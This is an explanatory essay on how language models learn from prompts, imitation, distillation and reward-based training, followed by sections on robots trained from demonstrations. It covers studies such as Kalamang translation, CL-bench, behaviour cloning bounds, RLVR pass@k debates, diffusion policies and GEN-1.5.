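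Random labels contain no rule to learn, so Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels consistently, calling every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". Small models kept answering according to the real meaning of the words, but the largest increasingly followed the reversed labels. Large models also did better than small ones when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They had to learn the link from the prompt, because nothing in pretraining connects praise with "foo".

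So large models do learn something new from a prompt, but they learn only a little in these tests. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to attach a different word to each, which may take no more than a few examples. The fruit prompt is similar because it combines familiar operations in an unfamiliar way.

Learning a whole language is a much larger task. Kalamang, spoken in the west of New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models material from a grammar book of more than 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, then tested them on translation. They scored the translations on a scale up to 100, by how many short strings of letters they shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. One of the researchers,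 who had learned the language from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the entire book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that researcher.

The book contains many example sentences with translations as well as explanations of grammar. Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately and found that nearly all the improvement came from the example sentences, so the improvement is weaker evidence of learning from an explanation than it first appears. An ordinary translation model did about as well after fine-tuning on such sentences. The grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is correct.

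The models learned to translate a language that was rare or absent in their training data, so recognition alone can't explain the result. But they learned mainly by analogy with translated sentences, and the experiment provides little evidence that they could apply a grammar rule after reading it. Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may make better use of grammatical explanations.

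### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether a prompt is a better way to teach a model than further training. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts and put the same facts in another copy's prompt. For the largest datasets, they included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because long prompts confused the model.

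The difference was largest for the reversal curse. One fact was that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, and the model had to pick the right name given the description. It chose correctly nearly every time with the facts in the prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after a description during training. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can use the whole sentence to answer the question, so the order of the name and description matters less.

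The model was also better at combining two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", when they were in the prompt than when it had been trained on them. In a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories, the prompt's advantage was smaller. It almost vanished for categories where the training data gave only the larger category they belonged to, and the model had to work out everything else from that. Putting facts in the prompt makes them easier for the model to use, but doesn't guarantee that it will draw every conclusion from them.

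Lampinen and colleagues then combined the methods by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts in its prompt, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt, though writing the extra data takes more computing. They tested only one model, now two years old, but other researchers had already found the separate effects in several models.

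### Learning from a manual

At work, people often have to learn a task from a long document that contains no worked examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material, including the legal system of a fictional country and the manual for a drone delivery service. Experts invented the material, altered real documents or used very obscure ones. Models solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the material, so contamination can't explain their scores with it.

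GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the average for ten models was 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, so a later release isn't always better at this. Models did best when the rules were explicit. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations but 16.8% of those that required finding a pattern in observations.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Each task has about 17 criteria, and a model gets no credit unless it meets all of them. If it met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about 43% of tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. In three quarters of the tasks it failed by a single criterion, it missed a local requirement, such as a prescribed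 warning or the order of steps.

When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list these requirements, its lists covered 94% of them. The researchers also had the model write such a list before answering, check its draft against the list and fix the mistakes, which raised the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. The model had understood more of the material than its first answers showed, but even with the list it didn't apply everything it had found.

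Everyday material was no easier. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses material such as messy group chats, and the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks. *CLBench-V* (2026) adds charts, maps and other images, and the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall.

These scores don't show how well AI learns from documents in December 2026, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-5.1 since it came out in November 2025. Newer models have been tested on HANDBOOK.md, in which a model with office tools has to follow long company policies. On its leaderboard, which accompanies Surge AI's tax-work benchmark *DAYJOB*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6%. These results can't be compared directly with CL-bench scores, because HANDBOOK.md tests tool use and obedience to instructions more than the learning of new knowledge.

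## Learning by imitation and learning by reward in language models

Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation, and so is fine-tuning on good answers. In both cases, developers look for the weights that make the demonstrated output as probable as possible. Suppose there are *n* demonstrations of *T* steps each, and at step *t* of demonstration *i* the demonstrator was in situation $x_{i,t}$ and did $a_{i,t}$. The best weights are then

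$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_{\theta}(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})$$

For a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is all the text before it, so the imitation objective is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. This objective doesn't measure whether an action succeeds, so a model that imitates weak chess players scores better on it by predicting their blunders.

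### Why small errors can compound

A model learning by imitation is trained only on situations that come from the demonstrator, but in use, its own output becomes part of its next input. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54 in the third line of a solution, it has to continue in the fourth line from an error that the demonstrator never made, and the demonstrations may not show how to recover.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this can hurt the learner's performance. Let ε be the learner's average error rate per step in the demonstrator's situations. If an error spoiled only its own step, the expected number of extra bad steps over *T* steps, compared with the demonstrator, would be ε*T*. Ross and Bagnell proved only that this number is at most ε*T*², and for some tasks no better guarantee is possible. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, ε*T* is 0.1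 and ε*T*² is 10.

The expected number of failed steps reaches 10 if all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of an error on the first step and no chance later, and a learner that never recovers from that error fails at all 100 steps. The expected number is lower if the errors are spread evenly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the chance of a first error at step *t* as ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), after which the learner fails at that step and every later one. Over 100 steps this adds up to about 4.9 failed steps, still 49 times the number from isolated errors.

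One remedy is to show the learner what to do after its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). DAgger trains a model on the expert's demonstrations and then lets it act. The expert labels each situation the model got into with the right action, and the next model trains on the old and new data together. After enough rounds, the extra penalty is roughly *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that a single error can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can repair any error for a penalty of 3, the extra penalty in the example is 0.3. If an error is irreparable, like driving off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before. The method also needs an expert who is available throughout training.

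Plain imitation may need less help than this suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how the performance gap between the learner and the demonstrator shrinks as the number of demonstrations, *n*, grows, whereas the earlier bound takes the error rate as given. They assumed that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model can represent this behaviour, and that it uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run is at most proportional to 1/*n*, however long the run is. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, which lowers the error rate per step. The performance gap then grows with the run's length, *T*, rather than *T*², and if each run is scored only as a pass or fail, the gap doesn't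 grow with length.

Experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game matched the prediction, and a simplified test of text generation mostly did. But the milder result depends on a consistent demonstrator. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with *T*², and people rarely continue a sentence in the same way twice. Compounding is therefore a real risk for long outputs, but the ε*T*² bound alone doesn't show that language models must suffer from it. (Robots face a harder version, since they can't take back a movement.)

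### Copying a stronger model

In early 2023, many developers thought they could match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning a small open model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of mostly public ChatGPT conversations. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

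On Natural Questions, however, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors in such confident answers.

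The same model did much better when the researchers trained it to imitate ChatGPT at just one skill. It scored 27 after training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test. A model needs many exposures to a fact to store it, so this was too little data to supply most of the missing facts. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, which would explain both results.

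Their finding dates from when open models were weak and student models were trained on ordinary chat answers. Developers now also train students on the teacher's written reasoning, which shows how to reach an answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared a seven-billion-parameter maths model with a version of it distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version solved clearly more problems, whether the models had one attempt at each problem or many.

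*The Distillation Game* (2026) separates the effect of training on another model's reasoning from that of training on answers alone. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raised this to 3.4%, and adding reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and adding reasoning raised it only to between 12% and 16%. Some of the large gain on GSM8K may come from learning to set out answers properly, since a score below 1% is suspiciously low even for a small model.

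A student model can learn only from what its teacher writes down. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student completed 41.5% of a set of tasks on websites after training on a teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. When each piece of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters, the student completed 31.0%, less than with no reasoning at all. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, the student completed only 24.4%, possibly because the teacher put less of its reasoning into the visible text.

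Anthropic says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (February 2026). Anthropic also accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, a joint advisory from three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, put the total taken from American models at billions of tokens. It says the companies involved had significantly shorter development times and lower training costs.

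Both accusers have an interest in making distillation look powerful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) and reached a narrower conclusion. It found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. That fits the 2023 results surprisingly well, given three years of progress. Distillation now transfers reasoning as well as style, but models still have to get their breadth from pretraining.

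### How an imitator can outdo the people it copies

A model that imitates one teacher will usually perform worse than that teacher, but with many teachers it can outperform them all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, giving them only the written moves, not the board or the rules. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had imitated.

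They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At temperature 1 the model chooses each move with the probability it has assigned to it, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose that the players in a certain position find the right move 40% of the time and choose each wrong move no more than 15% of the time. A perfect imitator gives the right move a probability of 0.4, so it plays that move 40% of the time at temperature 1, as the players do, but almost every time near 0.

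Low temperature thus works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues proved that without low temperature, an imitator of equally represented players can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. In the games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average. The gain was more than five points in a few positions, probably because weak players tend to blunder there.

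A vote removes only the errors that differ from player to player. If most players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. The third model never got meaningfully above 1500, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because stronger players play more alike. The moves in its training games were indeed less varied in common positions. The researchers also stress that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

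*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources: this removal of errors, skill selection and skill generalisation. In skill selection, the model follows each expert in that expert's own field. This alone could allow a model trained on the writing of doctors and lawyers to outscore every one of them on an exam covering both fields. In skill generalisation, the model combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. All three depend on varied training data.

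### Learning from a score

When a program can check the answers, as in maths and programming, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a widely used algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score *r* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

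In the earlier example, four of the sixteen solutions are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so *A* is +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training therefore makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

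A model learning by reward trains on its own attempts, so it encounters its own mistakes during training. Imitation allows this only if an expert is available during training. However, reward gives the model less information than a demonstration, which provides a separate target for every token.

### Memorising and generalising

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods directly. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on demonstrations, and RL is reinforcement learning.) They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the training commands were compass directions, and the test required commands such as "left" and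 "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. These are the percentages correct under the changed rule:

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The contrast comes more from the sharp drop after fine-tuning than from the gains after reinforcement learning, which were only about three points in the card game. A score of 1.3% is worse than picking commands at random, so the model was probably still giving compass directions rather than forgetting the streets. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some fine-tuning first, to make the model's output follow a stable format.

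Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this kind of failure to prompts that never changed. When every training example uses the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still predict the answer. When they varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests, including harder versions of the tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier comparisons didn't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of uneven data, training settings and weak base models. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning.

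*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far of the data the two methods use. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did as well in maths but worse on the other tasks, though reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. Fine-tuning came close when it used about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. It matched reinforcement learning when it also used the wrong attempts, bringing the total to about 138,000. The larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think is why they helped.

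This result has two limitations. Fine-tuning outperformed reinforcement learning with the best set of demonstrations, but 90% of that set came from a copy of the model already trained by reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model was imitating what another model had learned by trial and reward. The scores also depend on answer format as well as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the version trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and one fine-tuned version 1.1%. Guessing gives about 10%, so poor reasoning alone can't explain the 1.1%. Many answers must have been in a form that the test didn't accept, and part of the apparent generalisation is simply answering in the requested form.

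Narrow demonstrations produce brittle models, and reinforcement learning avoids some of this brittleness because the model generates its own varied data. But it is not a general law that models memorise when trained on demonstrations and generalise when trained on rewards.

### Does reward add abilities or bring them out?

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

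$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts.

Researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success over many attempts. When the researchers read the solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems that the base model had solved, they found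 sound reasoning for 24.

Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 26% to 47.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones.

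Later work mostly accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems like B, which the base model rarely solves. At a 2% success rate, there is an 85% chance that eight attempts all fail, so training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds a correct one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others, so the total hid the gains. Some of those gains could be due to chance, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The paper's stronger evidence is that training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's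 on difficult benchmarks.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher to overcome the lack of signal on unsolved problems. It identifies problems at or beyond the model's limit, provides guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new methods. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the new methods came from the teacher, so the gains are partly due to imitation.

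Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that covers both sides. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on the common digits narrowed what the network could do, while practice on the rare ones widened it until the network began to forget the common ones. They found a similar trade-off in language models, where practice on hard problems adds abilities but also causes forgetting. In maths, where the base model is already good, the forgetting can cancel the gain. The gain is visible in unfamiliar fields because the model has less to forget. They also found that language models stay very close to their starting point during reinforcement learning, which favours the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*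 (2026) also favours them, reporting that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning can add abilities, but the standard recipe mostly strengthens those a model already has. The experiments used fairly small open models and mostly short problems with one final answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might give a different result, as reinforcement learning did in Go.

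Strengthening old abilities can also let a model complete tasks that it almost always failed before. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, and would probably fail even with 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time, without having learned any new steps.

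## Robots taught from demonstrations

Language models can imitate text that people have already written, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists, so developers have to create one. An operator steers a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A computer saves the camera images and movements, and developers train a model to reproduce the movements. Roboticists call the trained model a policy, because it chooses an action for each situation.

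### How noise becomes a movement

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a typical policy, used at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) to control a robot with two arms and a gripper on each. The policy receives images from six cameras, a written instruction, and the position, angle and opening of each gripper. It outputs a plan of 16 steps, each lasting a tenth of a second. Each step consists of ten numbers for each arm, so a plan has 320 numbers. The robot carries out the first eight steps, and then the policy makes a new plan from new images.

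A diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, produces the plan. In training, a program takes a recorded movement *A* and adds random noise ε to it. The network receives the noisy movement, the robot's observations *O* and the noise level *k*, and has to estimate the noise. The loss is the squared error of its estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(O,\; A+\varepsilon,\; k)\rVert^2$$

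Suppose one of the 320 numbers is a forward movement of 4 cm, and the noise changes it to 7 cm. The right answer is 3, the amount of noise added, and an answer of 2.5 adds 0.25 to the loss.

When the robot is working, there is no recording to start from. The program begins with 320 random numbers, subtracts part of the noise that the network detects in them, and repeats this several times:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\,\bigl(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k)\bigr)$$

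A fixed schedule sets α and γ, which control how much the numbers change in each round. The final numbers describe a movement that suits the current images.

Starting from noise helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators steer left around a mug and half steer right, a network trained to predict the movement directly with the smallest squared error will average the two and hit the mug. A diffusion policy goes left or right, depending on the random numbers it started with. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced the method and reported that it consistently outperformed earlier ones on 15 tasks, some simulated and some on real robots. Planning several steps at once also leaves fewer points at which errors can compound, since a 40-second task has 400 steps but needs only 50 plans.

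### Skills in an afternoon

In September of that year, Toyota Research Institute (2023) announced that it had used diffusion policies to teach robots more than 60 skills, such as pouring liquids and using tools. Each skill took dozens of demonstrations and no new code, and the institute aimed to reach 1,000 skills by the end of 2024. It also promoted the method as teaching skills "in as little as an afternoon". In an interview quoted in the institute's *TRI is developing a new method to teach robots overnight*, its chief executive, Gill Pratt, said that machine learning had needed millions of training cases until recently, but "now it seems that we need dozens".

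The announcement gave no success rates, and an afternoon is the time it takes to add one skill in familiar surroundings. Two years later, the institute's researchers described policies trained on a single task as brittle when the task or the surroundings change. At that time, their training data covered 532 tasks, 362 of them recorded on real robots, so the institute probably missed its target, unless it left many skills out of the dataset.

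How can a few dozen demonstrations be enough? He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that the policy works like a lookup table. It finds the training image most similar to the current one and replays the movement stored with it. They trained a standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time, and then put the cup in between those places. A policy that had learned how the movement depends on the cup's position should produce an in-between movement. They scored each movement by how far it was from the nearest demonstration, compared with the distance between that demonstration and the next nearest:

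$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{new},\,\text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\,\text{second nearest})}$$

A movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5 and an exact replay scores 1. The policy almost exactly replayed a demonstration wherever the cup was, even when the researchers replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy can still grasp the cup this way because it chooses again after every short movement and can switch to a better match.

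He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. It matched the diffusion policy on the familiar cup positions and needed about 0.009 seconds per decision instead of 2.65. This shows that the task required only lookup, though it doesn't prove that the two work in the same way. In *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a robot hand that holds one object while handling another. Their system retrieves a stored demonstration, shifts it to where the object is now, and replays it. With three or four demonstrations per object, it succeeded 66% of the time, two to three times as often as diffusion policies. The programmers supplied the rule that a movement should shift with the object, which a diffusion policy has to learn from data.

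Both experiments used very little data, and the lookup explanation may not extend to larger policies. He and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model on points from the outline of a star. The model reproduced its training points when given 20 of them, but learned the outline when given 100,000. Image generators also shift from copying their training data to generalizing as the dataset grows.

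### What experience of other tasks adds

The TRI team tested whether training on many tasks helps a robot learn a new one. It pretrained a policy, which it calls a large behavior model, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, a third of them its own and the rest from public datasets. It then fine-tuned this model on the demonstrations for one task and compared it with a policy of the same design trained from scratch on that task alone.

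Robot experiments are noisy: if a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points over ten attempts and 7 points over 50. The team ran 1,800 attempts on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 in simulation. On the real robots, attempts alternated among the policies in random order, and the operators didn't know which policy was in control. Before each attempt, the operator arranged the objects to match a reference image laid over the live camera view. Other staff rescored about a quarter of the real attempts and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of them.

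On tasks missing from the pretraining data, the pretrained model did better overall than a policy trained from scratch. The policy trained from scratch never finished setting a breakfast table, and the pretrained model outperformed it on that task with 15% of the demonstrations. Across five difficult simulated tasks, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to do equally well. The team estimates that pretraining cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five overall, so a task that used to take 200 would take between 40 and 67. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the drop from millions to dozens that Pratt described.

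Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. The team compared the policies on 16 simulated tasks that the pretraining data did include. Under normal conditions, the pretrained and fine-tuned model was significantly better on three, worse on one and indistinguishable on the other twelve. With new lighting, colours and camera positions, it was better on ten.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model only matched the single-task policies in simulation, and it did worse than them on real robots under normal conditions. The team suspects that the model's small language component made it bad at following instructions, so it could perform many movements but couldn't reliably select the right one. Fine-tuning could also hurt performance. When turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 33.5% of attempts, well below both the single-task policy and its own result before fine-tuning.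 In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position.

Results improved steadily as the team added pretraining data, without sudden jumps, and the extra data helped most when the new task had few demonstrations. A programming error scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. A smaller rerun without the error gave better results under changed conditions, so the main experiment may slightly understate the benefit of pretraining. The team also didn't measure how much results vary when the same policy is trained twice. It warns that many robotics papers may be reporting statistical noise.

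### GEN-1.5 and the single demonstration

Generalist AI reports a much larger effect of pretraining. Its robot model GEN-1.5 had been pretraining for more than eight months when the company published its results in August 2026. The model's context window holds the last 30 seconds of video and movement. To teach it a task, a user puts a recording of 3 to 12 seconds into that window, and the robot then attempts the task. This is in-context learning with movements instead of words. On ten tasks, including opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

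The company also fine-tuned the model on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. After ten gradient steps, the model averaged 83%. The TRI team used 30,000 steps for each real task, although the amount of data per step can differ between systems. With a single step on one minute of data, the company's model reached 66.5% on one task.

These are the company's own results, on simple tasks that take seconds, and it calls the one-shot success rates modest. It doesn't report a success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration. A robot could guess that a closed jar on a table should be opened, so the recording may not account for all of the 59%.

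The improvised tool use is harder to explain as replay. Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a banana instead, the robot swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, a sequence of contacts that did not appear in the five minutes. The company searched descriptions of 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found no dustpan used in this way. Such a search could miss a similar movement with another object, such as scooping food with a spatula. The company also shows clips of the behaviour without saying how often it occurs. Still, replaying the fine-tuning movements could not have produced the dustpan movement. If that movement came from memory, the model still had to retrieve it from pretraining and apply it to a new object.

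This fits the company's remark that adapting GEN-1.5 is like reminding it of something it nearly knows. Its evidence is that ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Since so small a change was enough, the pretrained weights must already have been close to weights that can do the task. The size of the change proves little by itself, because ten steps at a normal learning rate can't move weights very far, whatever the model is learning. The company didn't deliberately put the test tasks into the pretraining data, but it didn't deliberately choose tasks that the data lacked either, and the recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, where jars and zips are common. GEN-1.5 therefore learns quickly from each new demonstration for the same reason that a chatbot learns quickly from each example in a prompt. To find out how far this speed extends, researchers have to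 test tasks that they know are missing from the training data.

### Tasks held back from training

In *HandsOn*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) did this for other robot models, using simulated hands with many joints. They recorded 18,000 demonstrations of everyday tasks and trained eight policies on 50 of those tasks, called Core-50. Another 16 tasks, called Transfer-16, had no demonstrations. Some of these used new objects, some combined skills from Core-50, and three involved soft materials such as towels. People had completed every task in the simulator, so none was impossible.

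The best policy succeeded in 29.1% of its Core-50 attempts. On Transfer-16, no trained policy reached a 1% success rate, and all of them failed every attempt on the soft materials.

Their failures at combining skills are the most informative, because the policies had practised each skill on its own. In one Core-50 task, the best policy opened a laptop to a requested angle and kept it there in 67 of 100 attempts. In another, it moved a computer mouse onto its pad and clicked it in 44% of attempts. If it could do one after the other equally well, it would complete the combined task about 29% of the time, but it never completed it. Together, the eight policies got through the laptop step in 146 attempts at the combined task, but they never got the mouse onto its pad. In 111 of those attempts, the robot pushed the laptop screen out of position again. Nothing in the scene marks the end of a step,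 and the policies had learned from demonstrations of single tasks, which never required them to notice that one step was finished and start the next.

The policies also did worse with new objects. They could often pass a block from one hand to the other, but when the object was a glue stick, the left hand picked it up in only 5 of 400 attempts. Two of the policies barely used the instruction. When the researchers changed which ball it named, these two still moved toward the original ball in 57% and 71% of cases. This is what we would expect if the policies had tied movements to scenes, as the lookup account suggests, but the researchers offer memorisation only as a possible explanation.

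Luo and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for two tasks, fine-tuning an already pretrained policy each time. Its success rate at putting a ball in a bowl rose from 7% with 10 demonstrations to 83% with 438, but at squeezing scissors it rose from 1% with 10 to only 44% with 439. These results don't contradict the figures reported for GEN-1.5, because the researchers didn't test that model and hands with 20 joints are harder to control than the grippers Toyota used. But they do show that dozens of demonstrations are not always enough for a robot to learn a physical skill.

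### A demonstration with rehearsal

A system published in November 2026 learns from one demonstration without training a robot policy. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, gave a language model tools for finding objects, grasping and planning movements. The model writes notes on a recording of a task, practises in a simulator and revises the notes after failures, while its weights stay fixed. After about a dozen practice scenes per task, the researchers freeze the notes and test the system on new scenes.

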